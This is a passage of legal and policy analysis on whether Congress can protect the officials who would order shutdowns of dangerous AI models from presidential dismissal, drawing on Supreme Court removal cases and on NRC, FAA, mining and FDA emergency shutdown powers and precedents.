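Both sides rely on the First Congress. In 1789 the House debated a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs under a secretary "to be removable by the President". Some members objected that these words implied Congress was granting the power. The House voted 30 to 18 to add a clause that assumed the President already had it, providing for the department's records whenever the President removed the secretary. It then voted 31 to 19 to delete the original words. Vice President John Adams broke a tie in the Senate in the President's favor. Taft treated this as a decision that the Constitution itself gives the President the removal power, and noted that Congress passed no law contradicting it for 74 years.

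McReynolds instead counted the speeches of the 24 House members who gave their views. Nine thought the Constitution gave the President this power, and 15 did not. Five of those 15 thought Congress should grant it, so they could support the result without accepting Taft's theory. The two majorities also had different members. Even on Taft's reading, the debate leaves open whether Congress could require a good reason for a dismissal. The members were arguing about whether the Senate had to agree to one, and the bill set no fixed term and listed no permitted reasons, so nobody had to vote on that question.

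Defenders of Congress's power also point to how the early government worked. From 1789 to 1836 the Postmaster General appointed and removed every postmaster, and the President could do neither. In 1790 Congress put purchases of government debt under a five-member commission that included the Vice President and the Chief Justice. The President could not fire those two, but he could dismiss the other three members, and the purchases needed his approval. He could also dismiss the Postmaster General, as happened to Granger. These examples show that Congress could limit the President's direct control over some officials, but they are weaker evidence that it could give a senior regulator full independence.

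The largest early restriction on firing officials is a poor precedent. In 1867 a Congress at odds with President Andrew Johnson over the treatment of the defeated South barred him from removing Senate-confirmed officials without the Senate's consent. The House impeached him after he tried to dismiss his Secretary of War, and the Senate acquitted him by one vote. Taft thought the law showed what happens when Congress can make a president keep subordinates he doesn't want. Congress repealed it in 1887. That year it also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members the President could dismiss for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Later commissions used the same model.

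The founding generation left very little evidence on whether Congress may require a reason before the President fires a commissioner, so the historical record seems too thin to settle the question for either side. The Court's answer has depended mostly on who sat on it. The record does support a president's right to fire cabinet members without the Senate's approval, but no current shutdown proposal conflicts with that right.

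### The dismissals and the executive order of 2025

President Trump tested the protection within days of returning to office. He dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, in February. In March he fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. In May he fired the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can have dangerous products taken off sale. His administration argued that the statutes protecting these officials were unconstitutional. He did not claim that any of the officials had neglected their duties.

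Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), gave the White House control over independent agencies by means other than firing. The order, signed on 18 February 2025, requires these agencies to send significant rules to a White House office for review before publishing them. It allows the budget director to forbid spending on particular activities where the law permits, and requires each agency to create a post for a White House liaison. It also makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on every employee. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

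The executive order's controls would apply to an AI commission. A shutdown order would probably not need White House review, which is mainly for rules, but the commission's rule on how to measure catastrophic risk would. The budget director could try to cut off money for the evaluations that a shutdown order depends on. If the Attorney General decided that "imminent" meant within a few days, the commission's lawyers could not argue otherwise in court without permission. A later president of either party would have little reason to cancel the executive order and give up this much control.

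### The interim orders

Wilcox sued, and at first the precedents favoured her. A federal judge in Washington reinstated her on 6 March, and an appeals panel suspended that ruling on 28 March, according to the law firm Constangy's *Out again*. The full appeals court reinstated her on 7 April by seven votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Emergency Motion on President's Removal Power*. Two days later, Chief Justice John Roberts removed her again while the justices considered the government's request.

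In *Trump v. Wilcox*, decided on 22 May 2025, the Supreme Court kept Wilcox and Harris out of office for the rest of the litigation. The majority thought the government was likely to show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power", but did not decide whether an exception covered them. It also said that letting a dismissed official keep using executive power would harm the government more than keeping a wrongly dismissed official from her duties would harm her. It added that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unusual structure and history, and the Court later protected a Fed governor in *Trump v. Cook*.

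Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, said the majority should have weighed the interest of Congress and the public in a board of specialists that the White House did not fully control, rather than Wilcox's interest in keeping her job. Kagan also doubted that the matter was urgent, since 14 presidents had governed under such limits after 1935.

A judge in Maryland reinstated the consumer-safety commissioners on 13 June, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Oust Top Consumer-Safety Officials* (2025) reported. On 23 July, the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), saying that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It told lower courts that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, even though they are not final rulings on the law. Neil Devins, a law professor, had already called the *Wilcox* order "marching orders of a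 sort" in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Deals Blow to Agency Officials Fighting Trump Firings*.

*Boyle* is the closer comparison for AI because the Consumer Product Safety Commission exists to protect people from dangerous products. The majority's short order did not discuss whether the dismissals might put anyone at risk. A dismissed AI official could argue that leaving a dangerous model running would be a far more serious harm, but nothing in either order suggests that the majority would give that argument much weight.

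### Winning too late

An official who loses at the interim stage may be out of office for most or all of the period that matters, because an AI emergency may last a few days and the litigation can take more than a year. Slaughter lost her job in March 2025, and a judge ruled in July that her dismissal was unlawful. In September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Had she won, she would still have been out of office for most of those 15 months.

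Few officials can afford to wait that long. Federal law bars an FTC commissioner from taking any other job, so a fired commissioner who insists that she still holds the office may have no salary and no right to earn one elsewhere. Bedoya resigned in June 2025, saying he could not go on without an income.

The earlier cases were also mostly about money. Humphrey died four months after his dismissal, and his executor won the unpaid salary in 1935. Wiener won his back pay in 1958, four years after the government abolished his commission. Neither ruling returned anyone to work, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in another dismissal case in February 2025 that courts may lack the power to reinstate a senior official at all.

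Meanwhile the agency may be unable to act. According to the legal blog Product Law Perspective, the consumer-safety commission regained a quorum only on 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed two new members. That was more than a year after the order in *Boyle*.

Repeated reinstatement causes a different problem. If an official in Wilcox's position had signed a shutdown order between 7 and 9 April, the developer would have argued that her authority ended when the Chief Justice suspended her return. A court would probably have upheld the order, because she was lawfully in office under a judge's ruling when she signed it. But her replacement could have withdrawn it immediately.

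## What the 2026 Supreme Court rulings leave available

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on President Trump's attempts to dismiss two officials. Rebecca Slaughter lost her seat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stayed in office while her case continued. Anyone who wants job protection for an official who can shut down AI models now has to show that the official is more like Cook than Slaughter.

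The rulings do not affect either shutdown bill, because both give the power to order a shutdown to cabinet secretaries, whom the President could already dismiss at will. The FRONTIER Act does not protect its Under Secretary from dismissal either. The rulings matter to drafters who think those secretaries are too political and would prefer an independent AI commission. Congress can still create one, but if its members can give orders to companies, Congress almost certainly cannot stop the President from firing them.

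### Trump v. Slaughter

At the start of Trump's second term, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made a Republican the chair, and the outgoing chair resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. He fired the two remaining Democrats that March, telling them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the July ruling in Slaughter's favour, because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same statute. On 22 September, the Supreme Court suspended the ruling and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

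The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts largely followed Taft's reasoning in *Myers*. He added that officers use the President's power, not their own, so the President must be able to dismiss them at will if voters are to hold him responsible for the officers' actions.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the House debate of 1789 had not settled whether Congress could limit the President's power to dismiss officials. Roberts replied that deciding the President had the power also settled that Congress could not limit it, because if dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the power to pardon. That reply works only if the power to dismiss is as absolute as the power to pardon, which was the point in dispute.

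The opinion's account of executive power matters most for AI. Roberts abandoned the "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" labels of 1935 and wrote that when an agency "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". His examples from the FTC's work were writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. He noted that the FTC can make a company obey an order, under threat of fines, before any court is involved. A shutdown order would work the same way, so a commission that could issue one would fall well within the ruling.

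Roberts gave little weight to the fact that Congress had relied on the old precedent for 90 years. He argued that protecting agencies from presidential control does not remove them from politics, because it makes them more dependent on Congress.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, possibly because it assumed presidents would not control those agencies, as they now do. Gorsuch warned that a business out of favour with the White House might get through one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from another. A shutdown power would give the President another way to apply pressure. Gorsuch also wants courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand over, so drafters would be wise to define the trigger for an order in the statute rather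 than leave it to regulation.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought presidents already had enough influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair and shaped its budget. She also argued that other safeguards, such as party-balance rules, depend on protection from dismissal. The National Law Review noted that only two of the FTC's five seats are now filled.

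The Court ruled only on the FTC. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service described as on "precarious legal footing". Lower courts will have to settle the harder cases one at a time.

### Trump v. Cook

Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". Governor Lisa Cook's term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). On 25 August 2025, Trump told her he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She sued, and the lower courts kept her in her job.

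The Supreme Court also left Cook in office, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that she won on the narrow ground that the Federal Reserve Act entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being removed, and Trump had given her neither. He would not have to hold a trial or meet her in person, and an exchange of documents might be enough.

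The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify removing her. The majority found the government's definition of "cause", which covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness, too lenient. It also rejected Cook's definition, which was limited to grounds such as neglect of duty and malfeasance, as too strict. It said that whether there was cause would depend partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's duties. Trump could therefore give Cook a hearing and try again to remove her. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* also raised this possibility.

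The majority held that courts can keep a Federal Reserve governor such as Cook in office during a lawsuit, a remedy that neither Slaughter nor Gwynne Wilcox of the labour board had. It also upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between this reasoning and *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

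### Could an AI agency copy the Federal Reserve?

There is a reasonable argument for giving the decision to suspend or shut down an AI model to experts who do not have to please the President, because the benefits of keeping it running come before the harm. Interest rates pose the same problem. A president may want low rates before an election even if they cause inflation later, and may want a popular and profitable AI model to keep running even if the risk is growing.

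Besides setting interest rates, the Federal Reserve supervises banks and can order them to stop unsafe practices. Sotomayor noted that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal anyway, so an AI agency could argue that it can issue binding orders to companies and still be independent.

The argument probably fails because the majority justified the exception by history, not by the importance or difficulty of the work. In *Slaughter*, Roberts described the Federal Reserve as a possible exception only "to the extent that" it follows the tradition of the early national banks. Those banks influenced the money supply, but they could not order another company to stop operating, and the founding generation created no independent body that could. The closest early precedent, a June 1794 law, suggests presidential control. It let President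 George Washington stop ships from leaving American ports when Congress was not in session, if he thought public safety required it.

Congress could instead give the shutdown power to the Federal Reserve. Its governors already have valid protection from removal, but the Court has not decided whether that protection would remain valid if they took on work unrelated to banking. A company facing a shutdown order would have every reason to raise that question in court, and few members of Congress would want to risk the central bank's independence on a case about AI.

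Copying the early banks more closely would mean creating a corporation whose private shareholders chose most of its directors. If the shareholders were AI developers, they would decide whether to shut down their own models or their competitors'. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that similarly let the largest coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest.

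### What a drafter can still try

Courts could strike down some of the remaining designs, and a hostile administration could get around others without going to court. The table rates only the risk of being struck down. The ratings are estimates, because no court has ruled on any of these designs for AI.

| Design | Legal risk | How a hostile administration could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected commission that issues orders | Very high | Fire the members and defend the dismissals in court |
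| Protected AI agency modelled on the Federal Reserve | High | The same |
| Protection for an under secretary who makes rules | High | Have the Secretary overrule the official |
| Protection for a chief evaluator with narrow duties | Medium | Ignore the evaluator's findings |
| Civil-service protection for technical staff | Low to medium | Reclassify or abolish their posts |
| Orders from sitting federal judges, on application | Low | Never apply |
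| Orders from a new tribunal whose judges have fixed terms | Medium to high | Never apply |
| Written reasons to Congress after a dismissal | Low | Give vague reasons |
| Notice or a hearing before a dismissal takes effect | High | Wait, then dismiss the official anyway |
| Outside findings that the Secretary must answer | Low | Reject them in writing |
| Fallback clause | Low | Depends on the fallback |

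### Protecting evaluators and career staff

The Supreme Court has twice let Congress limit the dismissal of inferior officers, in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) and *Morrison v. Olson*. *Slaughter* did not overrule either case, and Gorsuch said its holding concerned principal officers. But Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the President. At oral argument, the government did not deny that its argument extended to inferior officers.

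*Seila Law* had already limited this exception to officers who do not make policy, so removal protection for the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would write rules, would be hard to defend. It would be easier to defend for a chief evaluator who only tested models and certified the results. But removal protection makes an official look less like an inferior officer. The law should therefore let the Secretary reject the evaluator's findings. Otherwise, a company could argue that the post requires Senate confirmation.

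Including a protection against dismissal that may be invalid carries a risk, because a company might sue over it before a shutdown is ordered. A court would normally strike out the protection and leave the post in place, and *Collins* makes it hard for a company to undo an order on this ground. But in August 2025, the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld injunctions that stopped the National Labor Relations Board from pursuing cases against SpaceX and two other employers, because the limits on dismissing the board's members and its in-house judges were probably unconstitutional. A similar injunction could delay a shutdown for weeks, which may be longer than the emergency lasts.

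Career staff have a different kind of protection under civil-service law, which generally requires an agency to have a reason for dismissing them and lets them appeal. *Slaughter* did not mention an exception for them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the Court might be giving the President more power to remove federal workers, although other precedents protect them. Reclassification is the more immediate threat, because the law exempts jobs that involve making or advocating policy from these protections. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule extended this exemption to tens of thousands more posts.

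A shutdown law could state that testing models is not policy work and that the exemption does not apply to evaluators. This would make it harder to punish an evaluator for writing an unwelcome assessment, though it would not let evaluators shut down a model. Congress, a court or a later Secretary could still use the assessment after a change of government.

### A court that decides on application

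The President cannot dismiss federal judges with life tenure, so *Slaughter* does not affect them. One model for an AI court is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where 11 sitting judges assigned by the Chief Justice rule on the government's requests for secret surveillance. An AI court could have its own technical advisers, and its judges would gain experience with each case. They could also handle classified evidence, which the FRONTIER Act's hearing procedure does not provide for.

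The harder problem is who can bring cases to the AI court. Roberts treated the decision to sue on the government's behalf as central to executive power and wrote that Congress cannot separate it from the executive branch. Congress therefore could not protect the federal official who brings these cases from being fired by the president. It could also let state attorneys general bring them, as it already does under some federal consumer laws, and no president can fire those officials. Private safety groups would usually be unable to sue, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own, and fear of a future catastrophe that threatens everyone would rarely qualify.

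Congress could instead create a tribunal of AI specialists with fixed terms. Roberts left open whether Congress may protect judges like those on the Tax Court, who hear disputes between taxpayers and the government, from removal. Sotomayor asked why they should be an exception, since the majority treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive work. The tribunal would be easier to defend if it only reviewed the Secretary's orders, as the Tax Court reviews tax demands, but then it could do nothing if the Secretary never issued any.

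### Reasons for a dismissal

Congress has already tried requiring the President to give reasons for firing officials. The President may remove inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

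After *Slaughter*, the government would argue that even a 30-day wait interferes with the President's power to dismiss officials at will. *Cook* does little to answer that argument. Lisa Cook's hearing would determine whether there was cause to remove her, but if the President needs no cause, there is nothing for a hearing to decide.

A duty to explain a dismissal within a few days afterward is much safer, because it does not delay the dismissal. It could also give Congress evidence. If a president fired the Under Secretary two days after she warned about a model, Congress could compare the dated explanation with her warning.

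The Supreme Court recently let Shira Perlmutter, the dismissed Register of Copyrights, stay in office during her lawsuit, but stressed that it was not ruling on the merits. The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, so her case could help show whether a president can directly fire an official whom somebody else appointed. That would matter for an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

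### Outside findings and voting rules

Congress can require a Secretary to consider an outside body's findings and respond in writing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The Transportation Secretary already has to respond to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days. For a dangerous AI model, the deadline would have to be a few days at most.

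The members of an outside body might even keep their protection from dismissal. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. The limits are unclear, because Sotomayor's list of agencies the ruling might affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue safety orders. A testing body that could force developers to hand over their models would be harder to defend than one that relied on voluntary access.

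The safest place for a protected testing team is probably the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, because the President cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General. The team could test models and publish its findings. Under *Bowsher*, those findings could not bind the Secretary, but a Secretary who ignored a public warning from government testers would have to defend that choice.

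Voting rules could also restrain a commission whose members have no protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a simple majority, so that one party cannot act alone. But requiring four of five votes for a shutdown order would have the same weakness as a cross-party quorum, because a president could block every order by firing two members.

Requiring four votes to lift an order would make the order harder to lift with each dismissal. A company could then be stuck with an order that nobody had the votes to review. The law would need to let a judge end the order in that case.

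### If a court strikes the protection down

Roberts explained in a footnote that the Court has usually struck down only the invalid protection against removal and left the rest of the law in force. If Congress gave a shutdown power to an independent commission and a court struck down its members' protection, the President would control a power that Congress had meant to insulate from him. Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto an attempt to take the power back, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber to recover what it had granted by a simple majority.

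Drafters can include a fallback clause, which specifies what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. The budget law in *Bowsher* had one. If a court invalidated the Comptroller General's role, the spending cuts would take effect only if Congress passed them and the President signed them. The Supreme Court applied that clause after striking down the main procedure.

An AI law could provide that, if the commissioners lose their protection from removal, any order expires after 10 days unless a federal judge confirms it. The President would then control the commission but could not keep a company's model offline for long without persuading a judge.

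A simpler clause would cancel the shutdown power if the commissioners' protection failed. It would appeal to drafters who fear political misuse more than inaction. But it would also give every developer a reason to challenge that protection in court, to escape the shutdown power.

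## How other US safety regulators stop dangerous operations

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had for-cause protection against removal, but the agency's emergency power, which it uses to ground aircraft, dates from 1958 and has survived ten changes of party in the White House. Mine inspectors, the food regulator and the regulator of national banks can also stop a business without a prior hearing, and none of them belongs to an independent commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a reactor, is an independent commission.

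| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How fast | How long | Review | Can the President fire the decision-maker at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC suspends a licence | A violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other sufficient facts | The commission or its senior staff | At once, if safety requires it or the violation was wilful | Until a further order | 20 days to demand a hearing | The statute protects commissioners, but *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that very doubtful. Staff have civil-service protection |
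| FAA emergency order | The Administrator's opinion that an air-safety emergency needs immediate action | The Administrator | At once, with or without notice | Until the FAA replaces or withdraws it | For certificates, 2 days to dispute the emergency and 10 days to appeal | Yes |
| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger | The inspector | At once | Until an inspector finds that the danger has ended | 30 days to apply to a review commission | No, inspectors are career employees |
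| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspends a food facility | Reasonable probability that its food will cause serious harm or death | The Health Secretary or the FDA Commissioner | At once | Until the grounds no longer exist | Informal hearing within 2 business days | Yes |
| Closing a national bank | Insolvency and other listed grounds, or fewer than five directors | The Comptroller of the Currency | At once, without notice | Permanent unless a court removes the receiver | 30 days to sue | Yes, with reasons to the Senate |

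### Triggers, hearings and end dates

Mining law has the most useful definition of an emergency. An "imminent danger" is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the operator can fix it. The same test would work for AI. If a developer needed six weeks to install a safeguard, a danger that could cause a catastrophe within those six weeks would be imminent. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this test in place of its circular definition.

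The U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* also covers dangers that are not yet imminent but that existing technology cannot remove. The inspector files a notice, the Labor Secretary investigates, and anyone with an interest can ask for a public hearing. The Secretary may then close the area until a further public hearing shows that the conditions no longer exist. Many worries about AI fit this slower procedure better than an emergency one, because nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably follow its developer's intentions. Neither shutdown bill distinguishes between these two kinds of danger.

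A withdrawal order exempts the people who have to go in and fix the problem. Banning all internal use of an AI model could stop the developer's engineers from finding out what had gone wrong, so an AI order should let named staff keep running the model for that purpose.

The aviation power leaves much more to one person's judgement. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 46105. Regulations and orders*, the FAA Administrator only has to be "of the opinion" that an emergency exists to skip the usual procedures. But the FAA must then immediately start a proceeding on the matter. Someone who loses a certificate can also appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, but has to surrender the certificate first, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

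The NRC's procedure is probably the closest to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* lets a company argue that an immediate order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to answer. *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified that the staff bear the burden of persuading the hearing officer that they have "adequate evidence". The order stays in force during the challenge. If the hearing officer sides with the company, it still stays in force until the commissioners decide. The FRONTIER Act also requires "adequate evidence", so a court might look at the NRC's practice to decide what the phrase means.

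Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must offer a hearing much sooner, within two business days of suspending a facility, unless the company agrees to another date. If the suspension stands, the company submits a plan to correct the problem, which the agency normally reviews within 14 days. A developer under the FRONTIER Act might wait 40 days for a ruling. Evidence about an AI model is harder to assess than evidence of salmonella in a factory, but an informal hearing in the first few days could catch an obvious mistake, and a fuller hearing could follow.

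None of the five powers has an automatic end date, so the AI Kill Switch Act is normal in lacking one and the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit is unusual. But a food company has a corrective plan to carry out, and a mine reopens once an inspector finds that the danger and its causes have gone. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company no such condition to meet. A drafter who wants orders without an expiry date should at least include a condition for lifting them.

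Under mining law, the miners' representative also has 30 days to ask a review commission to reinstate an order that an inspector has lifted or weakened. An AI law could give the same right to a developer's employees or to a state. Congress would have more freedom to choose who could request a review, because the strict rules on who can sue in federal court do not apply to proceedings inside an agency. The President could probably dismiss the reviewers, but someone would have a right to object if the administration lifted an order.

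### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later the agency ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987); the other was already off for refuelling. An NRC transcript shows that the order came from the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff member, rather than from the commissioners.

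There had been no accident, but NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. That standard is vague, but the agency had concrete facts behind its judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that on one occasion a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were all asleep.

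Fines had not fixed the plant's management. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reported that the NRC had issued eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987, and that the company had paid $485,000 in penalties. During the two-year shutdown, the company reshuffled its management, reduced a large backlog of repairs and wrote a corrective plan for the NRC to approve. In August 1988 the agency proposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history. It also fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, its first penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

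The NRC had to improvise the restart because, as GAO found, it had no criteria for what the agency or the company should do after a shutdown. It settled on inspections, independent reviews and public meetings. Its head of reactor regulation also briefed Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to lift the order, with a list of technical work to finish before the plant could reach full power.

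By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Ronald Reagan, which was a mild test of whether the shutdown could survive political change because both were Republicans. The new administration did not have to do anything to keep the plant closed. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, keeping it closed that long would have required a final order and seven renewals, at least one of them after the inauguration.

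The NRC has not always been so strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 order with the agency's mild response to sleeping staff at the same plant in 2007, and finds no apparent reason for the difference. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 2007 case involved security guards, and a sleeping guard is a less direct danger than a sleeping reactor operator. But a standard as broad as "reasonable assurance" leaves room for officials to be lenient.

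### The DC-10, 1979

An American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on take-off from Chicago on 25 May 1979 and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections of the pylons that attach the engines to the wings. FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond then grounded only the DC-10s whose airlines had used a forklift as a shortcut during maintenance. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, these half measures encouraged a passengers' association to ask a federal court to ground every DC-10.

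Meanwhile, inspectors found cracks in other DC-10s. On 2 June the accident investigators at the NTSB telephoned the FAA to urge further inspections, and two days later they confirmed this in writing in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979). On 6 June, 12 days after the crash, the FAA suspended its approval of the DC-10's design. The order grounded 138 aircraft at eight US airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

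The Press' *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (1979) reported that the grounding had cost one airline $7.5 million in net losses and that the airline had searched the world for replacement jets without success. In July a judge hearing an appeal ruled that the suspension should end within 48 hours unless the FAA successfully appealed. According to The Press' *Blow to DC10 hopes* (1979), the agency's lawyer replied that a separate order would still keep DC-10s from taking off or landing in the United States. The FAA restored its approval of the DC-10 on 13 July.

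The FAA had acted before anyone was sure of the cause. In December, NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) blamed the crash mainly on damage from the maintenance shortcut, though it also criticised weaknesses in the design and in the FAA's oversight. The full grounding had covered many aircraft whose airlines never used the shortcut. An AI regulator would also have to choose whether to act before the cause was known, since investigators may need months to work out why a model misbehaved.

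The FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace. The airlines that flew them sued, and in *British Caledonian Airways Limited* the court held the ban unlawful because an international agreement required the United States to respect other countries' safety certificates. The ruling came in 1981, long after the ban had ended.

Most of the political pressure on Bond was to act faster. *DC10 pylons 'the same'* (The Press, 1979) reported that the passengers' association told a House subcommittee he should lose his job for taking too long. Bond stayed until 20 January 1981, the day President Reagan took office (FAA, *A Historical Perspective*), and his successor inherited the same emergency power.

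### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

A nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The FAA told airlines to warn their pilots, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

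The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's aviation agency followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March, and the United States that afternoon, more than two days after China.

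The FAA explained that satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had now linked the two crashes. Other regulators had thought it enough that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months. They turned out to be right, but the FAA's more serious delay came after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the danger and relied on a warning to pilots.

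President Trump announced the grounding, a day after Boeing's chief executive reportedly told him by phone that the aircraft was safe. The president could dismiss Elwell at will, and the Senate had not confirmed him as FAA administrator. Yet the FAA grounded the best-selling product of one of the country's largest exporters under a president who opposed much regulation. Presidential control can therefore help a shutdown as well as prevent one, especially when the public is frightened and other governments have already acted.

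The order lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the agency set new pilot training requirements.

### Why these powers have lasted

Regular use partly explains why these powers have lasted. Federal law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so withdrawal orders are an ordinary part of their work. US authorities closed 489 banks from 2008 to 2013, under presidents of both parties. But other powers have lasted with little use. The NRC has rarely ordered nuclear plants to shut down. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the campaign group TMIA, says that the 1987 order was the only time the agency had done so, though it also ordered five reactors shut in March 1979 over faulty earthquake calculations. The FDA also suspends few facilities because, as the Congressional Research Service's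 *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* explains, it can encourage companies to recall products voluntarily.

The agencies that hold these rarely used powers also have routine work. The NRC's inspectors and engineers handle licences and inspections every week, so they are still there when an emergency comes. An AI office whose only job was to wait for a catastrophe would be an easy target for cuts. Regular audits, testing and incident reports would justify keeping its staff in quiet years and teach them what normal operations look like.

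A technical trigger also helps, though its wording matters less than agreement about the facts. In a coal mine, everyone except those dealing with the problem must leave a working area when methane reaches 1.5% of the air, and a new president cannot easily dispute a gas reading. The aviation and nuclear triggers are much vaguer, but people outside the agency can still check whether a pylon is cracked or operators were asleep.

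Career inspectors probably have the most influence on whether a shutdown power is used. A president who dislikes mine closures would have to change the behaviour of hundreds of inspectors, each of whom can act before anyone in Washington knows about the danger. At the FDA, by contrast, Congress barred the Health Secretary from delegating the power to order suspensions to anyone below the Commissioner. That protects companies from an overzealous employee, but it lets a new president stop all suspensions through the choice of Secretary and Commissioner.

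An AI law could follow mining law by letting a senior evaluator stop a model for 72 hours. The Secretary would appoint the evaluator and could overrule them. But inspectors cannot make up for a weak system above them. In 2009, inspectors at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia issued 48 withdrawal orders for serious repeat violations, under a related section of the mining law. The operator fixed each problem just long enough to resume work, and in April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners.

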